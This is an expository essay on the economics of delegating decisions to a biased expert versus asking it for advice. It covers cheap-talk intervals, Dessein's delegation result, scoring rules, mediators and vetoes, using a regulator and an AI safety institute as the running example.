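# Delegating Decisions to Biased Experts versus Asking Them for Advice

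## The choice between taking advice and handing over the decision

To delegate a decision is to hand it from a person or body with the right to make it to another that knows more about the matter. The better-informed party usually wants something slightly different, so economists and political scientists study when delegating serves the original decision-maker better than keeping the decision and asking for advice. Legislatures face this choice with their committees, and treasuries face it with spending agencies. Governments now face it with the bodies they have set up to assess the risks of artificial intelligence.

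Suppose a regulator must set the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level depends on how dangerous a product is, which only a technical institute knows. Danger is scaled so that a regulator who knew it was 0.3 would choose a strictness of 0.3. The institute always wants 0.1 more, so it would choose 0.4. Before hearing from the institute, the regulator thinks every level of danger between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

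The regulator is the decision-maker (economists say "principal"), which has the right to decide and may keep it or hand it over. The institute is the expert (the "agent"). The danger of the product is the state, the fact that determines the best decision. The gap of 0.1 is the bias, b, which is how far apart the expert's and the decision-maker's preferred decisions would be if both knew the state.

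Comparing arrangements also requires a measure of harm. This is usually quadratic loss, the square of the distance between the decision taken and the best one, so a miss of 0.2 counts as four times as harmful as a miss of 0.1. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, also assume a state that may fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an expert who wants more than the decision-maker does, and quadratic loss. Their expert is a regional manager who wants a bigger plant than headquarters does, or a spending agency that wants a bigger budget than the treasury does.

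Suppose the regulator decides alone and learns nothing. Its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose instead that it lets the institute decide. The rule then comes out 0.1 too strict every time, for a loss of 0.01. (Jain and Roy let the decision run past 1, which keeps the gap the same even when the state is close to the top of the scale.)

Asking for advice should be better than deciding without information, but the institute will reveal little of what it knows. If it truthfully reports 0.3 and the regulator believes it, the regulator sets the rule at 0.3. The institute wants 0.4, so it reports 0.4 instead. A regulator who expects this subtracts 0.1, which gives the institute a reason to add 0.2, and so on. Precise advice therefore can't be credible, though vaguer advice can.

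A regulator who keeps the decision loses information, because the institute will not tell everything it knows to someone who would use it differently. If the regulator lets the institute decide, the institute will use everything it knows, but the regulator loses control because the institute will pursue the outcome it wants. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes the same trade-off for managers whose workers know local conditions better than they do.

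### Forms of delegation, and the need for commitment

In this literature, advice means only cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, that nobody can check and that binds nobody. Under full delegation, the expert may choose any option. Under limited delegation, the expert may choose only among options that the decision-maker fixed beforehand, for instance any strictness up to 0.9. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) defines the problem as one in which the decision-maker commits to a set of decisions and the expert picks a favourite from it.

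Delegation depends on commitment, which is the decision-maker's ability to leave the expert's decision standing after seeing it. Suppose the institute has the power to set the rule and sets it at 0.4. The regulator knows the institute's bias, so it can work out that the state is 0.3 and would like to change the rule to 0.3. An institute that expects to be overruled will no longer choose 0.4 when the state is 0.3. It will treat its decision as a message to the regulator and exaggerate, so the regulator is back to taking advice.

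How firmly a decision-maker can commit to delegating a decision is open to dispute. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, start from the claim that no such commitment is legally binding inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision and so keeps formal authority. A government can commit somewhat more firmly by writing the expert's powers into a statute that a minister cannot set aside alone, although the legislature can still repeal it.

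### Bias is neither error nor dishonesty

The institute in the example knows the state exactly but wants a different rule, perhaps because it will take the blame for an accident and not for the cost of compliance. An expert that drew its staff or income from the regulated firms could have the opposite bias.

An expert can also be unbiased but inaccurate. Suppose a second institute wants exactly what the regulator wants but measures the danger badly, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the regulator follows its estimates, the average loss is 0.01, the same as from handing the decision to the biased institute. More data, or several independent estimates, will shrink the error but won't reduce a bias that all the experts share. Competence and the quality of advice can also conflict, and *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theoretical paper on bureaucrats who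 advise political leaders, examines those tensions. The simplest models avoid the issue by assuming an expert who knows the state perfectly.

A biased expert need not be dishonest. In the example, everybody knows that the institute wants 0.1 more, and the institute may say so openly. It would exaggerate as an adviser, but it has no reason to deceive anybody once the decision is its own. How far an expert can mislead also depends on what others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two families. In one, outsiders can verify what the expert says, so the expert may withhold facts but cannot lie. In the other, outsiders can verify nothing. Experts may also dislike lying, which economists treat as a cost separate from the bias. A biased adviser who dislikes lying will exaggerate less than one who doesn't mind it, but will still want the stricter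 rule.

### Why asking for a probability does not remove the problem

Decision-makers can try to avoid an expert's bias by asking only how likely something is, not what to do. The expert supplies a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, and the decision-maker supplies the values. Much of the interest in surveys of experts on AI catastrophe rests on this division of labour. It works if the expert does not care what the decision-maker does, but an expert who cares and can guess how the decision-maker will act on a credence is in effect recommending an action by reporting one.

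*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has an incentive to forecast rain.

One can try to pay for accuracy. A scoring rule is a payment that depends on the probability the expert reported and on what then happened, and it is proper if an expert who cares only about the payment does best by reporting the true credence. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a standard quadratic rule as their illustration:

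payment = 100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

Here r is the report, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under this formula, an expert whose true credence is p but who reports r loses 100 × (r − p)² on average.

Suppose the regulator now uses it. A laboratory trial next year will show whether the product is unsafe, and the regulator will adopt a strict rule today if the institute reports a probability of at least 0.5 that the trial will find the product unsafe. The institute believes the probability is 0.3. Payments are in thousands of dollars, and a strict rule is worth 9 to the institute.

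| The institute reports | Average payment for accuracy | Value of the resulting rule to the institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (its true credence) | 79 | 0 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 9 | 84 |

The institute reports 0.5. If the strict rule had been worth only 3 to the institute, the total for shading would have been 78, and the institute would have told the truth. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) makes the general point that the expert is rewarded twice for one report, once for accuracy and once for the decision that the report triggers, and that only the ratio of the two rewards matters.

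Raising the accuracy payment reduces exaggeration less than one might hope. With the numbers above, every institute with a credence between 0.2 and 0.5 will report 0.5, a band 0.3 wide. Multiplying the payment by a hundred, to a maximum of $10 million against a stake of $9,000, narrows the band only tenfold, to 0.03. No payment eliminates the band, because an expert with a credence just below the threshold loses almost nothing by reporting the threshold instead. The problem is worse for rare events. If the regulator acts at a probability of 10% and the institute believes 4%, the institute loses $360 on average by exaggerating under the original rule.

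Better remedies all require the decision-maker to know the expert's stake. Boutilier proposes subtracting that stake from the expert's payment. The regulator deducts 9 from the institute's payment whenever the regulator adopts the strict rule, so the institute has no reason to prefer either outcome. If the regulator knows the stakes only to within a range, the gain from misreporting can still be as much as twice the width of that range. An expert may also refuse to take part on these terms. To rule that out, the decision-maker must be prepared to pay as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the expert. Boutilier advises preferring experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, whose stake is small, or whom the decision-maker can require to forecast.

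Lovén and Tarkoma instead move the threshold. In the example, the regulator would announce that it will act only on reports of 0.8 or more. An institute with a credence of 0.5 is just willing to accept the penalty for claiming 0.8, and one with a lower credence is not, so the regulator adopts the strict rule in exactly the cases it wanted to. It must stick to the announced threshold even though it knows that many of the reports are inflated. The method fails once the stake passes 25, because an institute with a credence of 0.5 would then rather claim certainty than lose the rule, and no threshold sorts the cases correctly.

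Even an expert with no stake in the decision may misreport under a proper scoring rule. A report of 0.5 pays 75 whatever happens, and Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster will prefer that certain sum to a riskier payment with a higher average. An expert may also misreport when the forecast is about the results of the decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a case in which a forecaster who cares only about the score understates how good the better of two actions is. The decision-maker takes the worse action, the forecast for that action proves correct, and nobody tests the forecast for the better one.

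Scoring rules can keep an expert honest when the expert's stake is small and known and the question will resolve soon. None of these conditions holds when a government asks an interested body for the probability of a disaster decades away.

### Fifty years of theory

The formal study of the choice began with Bengt Holmström's Stanford dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, which Holmstrom (1979) dates to December 1977. His paper *On The Theory of Delegation* circulated from 1980 and was published in 1984. Holmström studied a decision-maker who sets limits on the expert's discretion in advance. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied advice and showed that a biased expert in effect reports only the range in which the state lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, and the theorem still holds.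 Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two arrangements and found that the decision-maker should delegate unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Alonso and Matouschek later worked out when the best limit on an expert is a simple interval, such as a cap.

### What each kind of evidence can show

To judge whether a decision-maker was right to delegate, one would want to know the state of the world, the expert's bias, and what would have happened if the decision-maker had asked the expert for advice instead. No evidence from outside the laboratory provides all three.

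A formal model can establish exactly what follows from an assumed bias, but it cannot show how large a real agency's bias is. The results also depend on the set-up. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that the case for delegation weakens when the decision-maker has private information or cannot tell in advance how far the expert's aims differ from its own.

Experimenters can set the state and the payoffs. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, managers and workers face a choice among three projects, and the treatments differ only in how often their interests conflict. This kind of design isolates cause and effect, and it can also reveal motives that the models leave out. For example, Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep control. However, a minister with a department and a career at stake may not behave like a laboratory subject.

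Field studies of legislatures, firms and public services involve real stakes, but the researcher seldom observes the state of the world on which the right decision depends. Selection is also a problem. Sensible decision-makers delegate to experts they already trust, so delegated decisions may turn out well for reasons unrelated to delegation. Habits matter too; Dessein and Holden cite a survey of 100,000 IBM employees in 50 countries that found wide differences in attitudes to hierarchy. Evidence from central banks has a similar weakness, since countries that make their central bank independent tend to differ in other ways from those that do not. However, it covers many years and has an outcome, inflation, that is easy to measure.

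Court decisions settle who has the last word when an agency and a judge read a statute differently, which is a question about commitment and control, but they seldom show whether the agency's policy was good. Surveys of stated probabilities record what experts are willing to tell a questioner, usually with no payment for accuracy and sometimes with a stake in the answer. The founding documents of the AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office show what governments have handed over on paper. These bodies are only a few years old, and a legal power that an office has hardly used is weak evidence of how the office would use it in a crisis.

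## Theory: how much a biased expert's advice reveals

The regulator can't trust an exact figure from the institute, so suppose it asks only whether the danger is low (below 0.3) or high (above 0.3). If the institute answers "low", the danger could be anything from 0 to 0.3, and the regulator's best decision is the midpoint, 0.15. If the institute answers "high", the best decision is 0.65.

The institute still wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the regulator does, but it now has no reason to lie, because the only exaggeration available to it would move the rule by 0.5. At a danger of 0.2, it wants a strictness of 0.3. Answering "low" makes the rule 0.15 too lax for the institute, while "high" would make it 0.35 too strict, so it answers "low". At a danger of 0.35, it wants 0.45 and answers "high", which gets closer. At exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both decisions, so it is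 indifferent between the two answers.

The regulator cannot choose the line freely. If the line were at 0.5, the regulator would choose 0.25 after hearing "low" and 0.75 after hearing "high", and the institute would answer "high" whenever the danger exceeded 0.4. A regulator who noticed this would take "high" to mean "above 0.4" and adjust both decisions. The institute would then switch to "high" at 0.35, then at 0.325 as the regulator kept adjusting, and so on down to 0.3, where the process stops.

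At that point the two sides are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same. Crawford and Sobel proved that under fairly general assumptions every equilibrium of cheap talk consists of interval reports like these.

Two extreme cases are simpler. If both sides want the same thing, the expert can reveal everything, and if one side's gain is always the other's loss, advice is worthless. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and Crawford and Sobel wrote their paper to understand the cases in between.

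### How many distinctions the expert can draw

Take any two neighbouring intervals. If the state lies exactly on the boundary between them, the expert must be indifferent between the two resulting decisions, or an expert with a state slightly to one side would send the wrong message. The expert's favourite decision at the boundary is the boundary plus b. The two decisions must be equally far from that point, which puts the upper decision 2b further from the boundary than the lower one. Each decision is the midpoint of its interval, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower. If the boundaries are t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, then

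tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

In the example 4b is 0.4, and the intervals are 0.3 and 0.7 long.

This rule limits the number of messages. With j messages and a first interval of length ℓ, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

jℓ + 2j(j − 1)b = 1

The first of the j intervals has a positive length only if the bias b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)). Two messages therefore require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24. Above 1/4, no advice from the expert is credible, even though both sides still want a stricter rule for a more dangerous product.

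The decision-maker's average loss follows from the lengths. When the state could be anywhere in an interval of length ℓ, choosing the midpoint gives an average squared error of ℓ²/12. Jain and Roy weight the intervals by their lengths and get, for j messages,

loss = 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3

The first term is the loss if the intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because their lengths differ. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, the total loss is about 0.0308. This is well below the loss of 1/12 (about 0.083) when the regulator has no information, but about three times the loss of 0.01 when the regulator lets the institute decide.

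*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with a bias of 0.05, which allows three messages. The boundaries between them are 4/30 and 14/30, or about 0.13 and 0.47, and the resulting decisions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The loss is about 0.0159, roughly half the loss at a bias of 0.1.

The intervals always get longer in the direction of the expert's bias. An institute that leans towards strictness can be fairly precise about a safe product, because saying "safe" goes against its wishes, but its warnings are vaguer. With a bias of 0.1, "high" covers every danger from a moderate 0.3 to the worst case.

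The institute suffers from this too. In any equilibrium of advice, its average loss is the regulator's average loss plus b², for a total of about 0.041 here. If it could commit to reporting the truth, the regulator would always set the rule at the true state and the institute would lose only 0.01. Before it learns the state, the institute would therefore prefer to give up the ability to exaggerate.

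### Which equilibrium to expect

For a bias of 0.05 there are three equilibria. In one, the institute uses three messages. In another it uses two, and the loss is 0.0233. In the third, called the babbling equilibrium, the regulator ignores whatever the institute says and sets the rule at 0.5. The institute then has no reason to say anything informative, so the regulator is right to ignore it. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. A theory that allows advice to be either useful or ignored predicts little, so economists have looked for reasons to expect the most informative outcome.

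The usual reason for assuming the most informative equilibrium is that both sides prefer it on average. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this compelling, because an expert who knows the state may not prefer that equilibrium. For example, if the institute has a bias of 0.1 and the danger is 0.4, it wants a strictness of 0.5. A regulator who isn't listening will choose exactly 0.5, whereas an honest "high" leads to 0.65.

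The standard tests that game theorists use to weed out implausible equilibria don't help either. They depend on how a listener would react to a message that nobody was expected to send, but a babbling expert can use every message at random, which leaves no unexpected ones. A stricter test by Joseph Farrell rules out too much, since in the uniform-quadratic case it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

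Chen and colleagues propose their own test, "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium fails if an expert who has observed the lowest possible state would rather prove that state than accept the equilibrium's outcome. At a danger of 0 and a bias of 0.1, the institute wants 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, so it would rather prove the product harmless and get 0. With two messages it gets 0.15, which it prefers to 0. Under the conditions of the example, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes.

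One reason to expect a real expert's behaviour to pass the test is that experts often have some evidence they can show. If the institute could prove that the danger is no higher than its true level, perhaps by releasing the results of safety checks the product passed, babbling would break down and the most informative equilibrium would survive. If it could instead prove that the danger is at least as high as its true level, it would do so in the worst case, then in the next worst, and so on until it had revealed everything.

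Chen and colleagues also introduce a small chance that the expert is honest and the listener credulous, or a small penalty for lying. As the chance or penalty shrinks to zero, only equilibria that pass the test remain, provided that the expert never sends a lower message for a higher state. Without that condition, any equilibrium can survive in a version with honest and credulous players but finitely many states and messages.

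Gordon and colleagues reach the same result with a model of learning. They assume that both sides share an ordering of words, so that a higher word never stands for less danger, and that each side repeatedly adjusts to what the other did last. With a bias of 0.05 and three words available, the boundaries move to 4/30 and 14/30 from any starting point. Babbling does not last because the regulator would take an unused bottom word to mean a danger of 0 and an unused top word to mean a danger of 1, and some institutes would then want to use them.

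Their argument also implies that an expert with an upward bias ends up using only the top of the scale. On a ten-point danger scale, an institute with a bias of 0.05 would report only 8, 9 or 10, and a regulator who knew this would read 8 as "safe".

These arguments justify treating the most informative equilibrium as the normal case, as comparisons of advice with delegation generally do. But they do not guarantee that a particular government that has stopped listening to an adviser will start again, because an adviser who is ignored has no reason to give informative advice, and the government therefore has no reason to listen.

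### Advice through a go-between

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, asked how much a neutral mediator could help. The expert reports privately to the mediator, who recommends a decision that the decision-maker is free to reject. The mediator helps by adding noise. Just passing on the reports or making them less precise would not help, since the expert could do that alone.

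With a bias of 0.1, one of the best schemes has the mediator recommend 0.10 if the reported danger is below 0.04, 0.18 if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is above 0.32. But in about 0.8% of cases, chosen at random, the mediator recommends 0.10 whatever the institute reported.

Without the noise, the regulator would set the rule at 0.02 after the lowest recommendation, because 0.02 is the middle of the lowest interval. An institute that finds a danger just under 0.04 wants a rule of almost 0.14, so it would claim that the danger was in the next interval up and get 0.18. With the noise, about one in six recommendations of 0.10 is false, and the true danger in those cases may be serious. The average danger when the regulator receives that recommendation is then exactly 0.10, so the regulator follows it, and the institute is willing to admit that a product is very safe. The occasional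 errors are harmful, but the noise makes a third level of advice possible.

The lowest loss that any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3, for biases up to 1/2.

| Bias | Messages in direct advice | Loss from direct advice | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
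| 0.5 | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A mediator improves only very slightly on direct advice when the bias is small. The improvement is largest at a bias of 1/4, where direct advice has just become worthless and a mediator cuts the loss by a quarter. At a bias of 1/2 or more, a mediator doesn't help.

A channel that sometimes garbles the expert's message can also supply the noise. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that a little of this noise raises welfare at almost every level of bias. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the right amount does as well as any mediator.

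For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of direct talk work as well as a mediator, using a scheme that Vijay Krishna and John Morgan devised. With a bias of 0.1, the institute first says whether the danger is below 0.2. If it is, the regulator sets the rule at 0.1. If not, the two sides draw lots. With probability 4/9, the talks end and the regulator chooses 0.6. Otherwise, the institute says whether the danger is above 0.4, and the regulator chooses 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. An institute that sees a danger of 0.19 might want to overstate it to get 0.3, but the risk of getting 0.6 deters it. The average loss is 0.03, the same as with the mediator.

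When the expert's bias is between 1/8 and 1/2, no fixed number of rounds of direct talk can match the best mediator. But it is hard to picture a public body using either a mediator or the two-round scheme. A mediator would have to ignore alarming reports at random, even after the first accident, and the two-round scheme works only if both sides stop talking when the random draw requires it.

### Public studies that change the advice

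The bias has been fixed so far, but Jain and Roy let it depend on something neither side knows yet. In their example, the gap between the plants that a regional manager and headquarters want is wider when demand is strong. Headquarters can commission a public study of demand before the manager gives advice about local conditions. The study gives no information about those conditions, but it changes how much the manager can credibly say about them, because good news about demand increases the manager's expected bias.

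In the main example, the manager's bias is 0.0249 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong, with an average of 0.08. With no study, the manager can send three different messages. A study that fully revealed demand would allow five messages if demand were weak, but if demand were strong, the manager's messages would convey no information. The best study is deliberately vague. It issues one of two reports, which imply expected biases of about 0.027 and 0.146 and allow four and two messages respectively. On a normalised scale, headquarters loses 0.0227 with this study, 0.0243 with full disclosure and 0.0257 with no study.

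Vagueness helps because the value of advice has a kink at each level of bias where the expert loses a message. Just below such a threshold, extra bias distorts every message the expert has. Just above it, the expert has one message fewer, and extra bias reduces the value of advice by less. The study cannot lower the manager's bias on average, but it can spread it out, sometimes to one side of the threshold and sometimes to the other. Headquarters does better with this spread than with the manager at the threshold.

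A vague study also gives headquarters a worse forecast of demand. Headquarters can avoid this problem by keeping the detailed figures private and publishing only a broad category, since the manager's candour depends only on what is public. Jain and Roy apply the same reasoning to a treasury that keeps its own detailed forecast private while spending agencies see only the official one. If an ideal mediator handled the advice, full disclosure would be best.

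Across a wide grid of cases, Jain and Roy found that a partly vague study was best about 38% of the time. Studies with two vague reports, as in the main example, were best in only about 7% of cases, and they reduced headquarters' loss by at most about 10% compared with the better of full disclosure and silence. The study in the main example would no longer be optimal if the lower bias fell by more than about 0.00002.

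## Theory: why full delegation can beat advice

If the regulator lets the institute decide, the institute sets the strictness above the regulator's ideal by its bias, b, so the regulator's loss is b² whatever the danger. When b is 0.1, this is about a third of the loss from relying on the institute's best advice. Dessein showed that delegation beats advice in a wide range of cases.

With advice, the regulator chooses either 0.15 or 0.65, which is right on average but can miss by as much as 0.35. The advised rule is better than the delegated one in 40% of cases, when the danger lies within 0.1 of 0.15 or 0.65. Delegation is still better overall because advice leads to large misses in the remaining cases. Quadratic loss weights those misses heavily, but even the average miss is larger under advice, at 0.145 compared with 0.1 under delegation.

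Asking for advice in effect lets the institute choose between two rules, because the regulator will set 0.15 or 0.65 depending on what the institute says. Full delegation lets it choose any other rule as well. When the danger is between 0.05 and 0.55, the institute's favourite rule lies between those two. Over that range, both advice and full delegation make rules 0.1 too strict on average, but under advice the error also varies around that average, which adds 0.0208 to the loss. Removing the middle options therefore makes the rules less precise without making them less strict on average. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) gives this as the reason why full delegation is often better than advice.

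The institute also prefers to decide, since its own loss falls from about 0.041 to zero. Delegation avoids the risk of babbling as well. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models an expert who must first gather the information. It finds a single equilibrium under delegation, whereas under advice there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the expert does not gather the information.

### How the comparison changes with the bias

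| Bias | Loss from the best direct advice | Loss from full delegation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.9 |

Delegation has the largest relative advantage when the two sides nearly agree, because advice deteriorates quickly as soon as there is any bias. At a bias of 0.01, the institute can send seven different messages, and the top one covers every danger from about 0.74 to 1. The most serious dangers, which make up about a quarter of the scale, therefore all get the same warning.

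The reason is that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest interval has almost no length, n intervals growing at this rate cover about 2bn² of the scale, so about 1/√(2b) of them fill it. Putting that number of messages into the formula for the loss from advice makes each of its two terms about b/6, for a total of

loss from advice ≈ b/3, against a loss from delegation of b²

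Halving a small bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. As Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof summarise Dessein's intuition, a biased expert's reports are distorted by an order of magnitude more than the expert's decisions. The argument applies only to decisions with many possible levels. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found in *Accept or Reject* that advice does as well as delegation for a yes-or-no decision when the bias is small.

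The approximation is poor for larger biases, but there is a short exact argument. No advice, direct or mediated, can bring the regulator's loss below b(1 − b)/3, the figure that Jain and Roy use for an ideal mediator. Full delegation has a lower loss whenever b is below 1/4. Direct advice can convey information only when b is below 1/4, so full delegation is better in every case where direct advice could help.

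When the bias b is between 1/4 and about 0.289, the regulator still does better by delegating than by deciding alone, although an ideal mediator would now do better than either. Above about 0.289, b² exceeds 1/12, so a regulator without a mediator should keep the decision and set the rule at 0.5.

### Bias relative to uncertainty

The 0.289 is the standard deviation of a state that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With quadratic loss and a constant bias, delegating is better than deciding uninformed if the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the state, whatever its distribution. Comparing delegation with advice is harder, because the intervals depend on the shape of the distribution. Dessein's general result is that the decision-maker should delegate as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty, but it gives no universal threshold like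 1/4.

Whether to delegate therefore depends on how much the decision-maker still has to learn. Suppose published accident data show that the danger lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The institute's bias is still 0.1, but that is now a third of the remaining range, so its advice is worthless. Full delegation still leads to a loss of 0.01. If the regulator chooses 0.55 without consulting the institute, its loss is only 0.0075, so it should take the decision back, even though the institute's bias and competence have not changed.

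More uncertainty does not always strengthen the case for delegation, because the bias may grow too. *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* models an expert whose aims diverge further from the decision-maker's as the state moves away from what everyone expected. Stretching the whole range of states then increases the losses from advice and delegation in the same proportion, so it never makes delegation better where advice was better before.

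Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, generalized Dessein's result for small biases by proving that the loss from advice remains proportional to the bias under a broad class of distributions, even if the bias varies with the state. The distribution changes only the multiple. For example, if the likelihood of each level of danger is proportional to that level, Dilmé's formula gives a loss of about 0.27b instead of 0.33b. The loss is smaller because a regulator who expects high dangers already chooses a rule above the midpoint of each interval, which removes some of the institute's reason to exaggerate.

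### Handing the decision to an intermediary

When the bias is fairly large, the regulator may do better to give the decision to someone whose aims lie between its own and the institute's. Dessein found that such an intermediary can limit the loss of control and still preserve enough communication. Unlike the mediator of the previous section, who only recommends, the intermediary makes the decision.

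Suppose the institute's bias is 0.3. The regulator would lose 0.09 by delegating fully and 0.0833 by deciding alone, and direct advice would convey nothing. The regulator instead appoints a commissioner who knows no more about the danger than the regulator does but wants rules 0.15 stricter. The gap between the commissioner and the institute is only 0.15, so the institute can credibly send either of two messages. The regulator loses 0.0433 because the advice is vague and 0.0225 because the commissioner is biased, or 0.0658 in total. This is even less than the 0.07 it would lose with an ideal mediator.

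An intermediary does not help when the institute's bias, b, is small. Appointing a commissioner whose aims differ from the institute's by a small amount x adds about x/3 to the loss from missing information and cuts the loss from biased decisions by about 2bx, so it is worthwhile only if b exceeds 1/6. The gains are modest at first; at a bias of 0.2, the best intermediary reduces the loss from 0.04 to about 0.038. Above a bias of about 0.35, the regulator should decide alone.

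A government could apply this by appointing a board that partly shares a technical agency's outlook and letting the agency advise the board. But the government would have to know its own aims and the agency's well enough to choose a board whose aims lie between them, and it would have to let the board's decisions stand.

### Why the decision-maker must be able to hold back

The figures for delegation so far assume that the regulator commits to leaving the institute's rule in place, even though it could subtract the bias and reach its own ideal. One unexpected correction reduces the regulator's loss by 0.01. But once the institute expects corrections, delegation works like advice again, and the regulator loses 0.0208 more on every later decision than it would have by keeping its commitment.

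Self-interest may therefore keep a regulator with a long series of similar decisions ahead of it from overruling the institute. A single, very important decision doesn't provide that reason, so something else has to commit the regulator, though the commitment need not be absolute. Overruling the institute gains the regulator b², so a procedure is enough if it imposes a burden greater than b² on a regulator that overrules. A requirement to pass new legislation might be sufficient. The closer the two sides' aims, the weaker the barrier needs to be.

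Mylovanov classifies the possible arrangements by which decisions the decision-maker may impose after seeing the expert's proposal. The proposal is only advice if the decision-maker may impose any decision, and the expert has full delegation if it may impose none. Even a little freedom to override the expert can do harm. Suppose the regulator may replace the institute's rule only with a strictness of 0.5. After any honest proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, the regulator would want to impose 0.5 because it would be closer to the true state than the proposal. The institute would therefore stop making those proposals.

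### Keeping a veto

Allowing the decision-maker a single alternative to the expert's proposal is the same as giving it a veto, with that alternative as the fixed default if it rejects the proposal. Vetoes are common in government. Under the British Parliament's negative procedure, for example, delegated legislation becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme, even though the decision-maker can always choose not to use it.

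Suppose that a veto leaves the product with no rule, a strictness of 0, and that the bias is again 0.1. If the danger is 0.05, the institute wants 0.15, but the regulator prefers no rule. If the institute always proposed its true favourite, the regulator would reject any proposal below 0.2. The institute expects this, so it has an incentive to exaggerate moderate dangers. In the standard equilibrium, products with a danger below 0.1 get no rule, and the institute proposes 0.4 for every danger from 0.1 to 0.3. The regulator is just willing to approve 0.4, because the average danger behind that proposal is 0.2, which is as far from 0.4 as from 0. For dangers above 0.3, the institute proposes its true favourite and gets it.

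The regulator's loss is 0.016 with the veto, compared with 0.01 without it. The veto improves the rules for the safest products, but those for moderately dangerous products are now up to 0.3 too strict, because the institute has to propose a large increase in strictness to get any increase.

For a state spread evenly between 0 and 1, Mylovanov restates Dessein's condition as a threshold. With a default of d, full delegation beats the veto if

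b ≤ (1 − d)/3

Above this threshold, the veto is better than full delegation as long as the decision-maker is not too averse to large errors. If the default is no rule, the threshold is 1/3. At that level of bias, the regulator already prefers deciding alone to full delegation, so the veto improves only on an arrangement the regulator should not have chosen. With a default of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/6.

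A stricter default changes the result. Suppose the rule is 0.9 if the regulator rejects the proposal, and the institute proposes 0.4 because the danger is 0.3. The proposal is 0.1 too strict for the regulator, but the default would be 0.6 too strict, so the regulator approves. It rejects only proposals above 0.9. The outcome is therefore the same as letting the institute choose any rule up to 0.9. The regulator's loss is about 0.0087, slightly lower than under full delegation.

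This example illustrates a general result from *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov, 2008), which proved that a veto with a properly chosen default can give the decision-maker the best outcome possible without payments. In the working version, the main condition rules out an expert who leans towards higher decisions when the right decision is low and towards lower ones when it is high. An institute that always wants stricter rules meets this condition.

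The two findings are compatible because Dessein takes the default as given, while Mylovanov lets the decision-maker design it. The designed default also makes the veto almost useless, since it must be so unattractive that the decision-maker approves nearly everything. In the example, the best default is 1 − b, so a smaller bias requires a more extreme default.

This would be awkward for a legislature, because if it rejected a proposal from an institute that favours strictness, the rule that took effect would have to be stricter than almost any the institute would propose. Real defaults tend to be the existing law or something more restrictive. Mylovanov mentions a US appropriations act for 2006 that provided $340 million for a visitor-tracking system but withheld $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. The default was therefore about half the money, whereas the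 theory recommends a default close to the top of the range for an agency that wants to spend more than Congress does.

A veto also usually has several equilibria, so both sides need to expect the same one. Mylovanov suggests they can sometimes arrange this, citing a case in which NASA and Congress wrote down how they expected an appropriations law to work. A veto is simpler than a detailed grant of powers because the legislature has to specify only the default, not every decision the expert may make.

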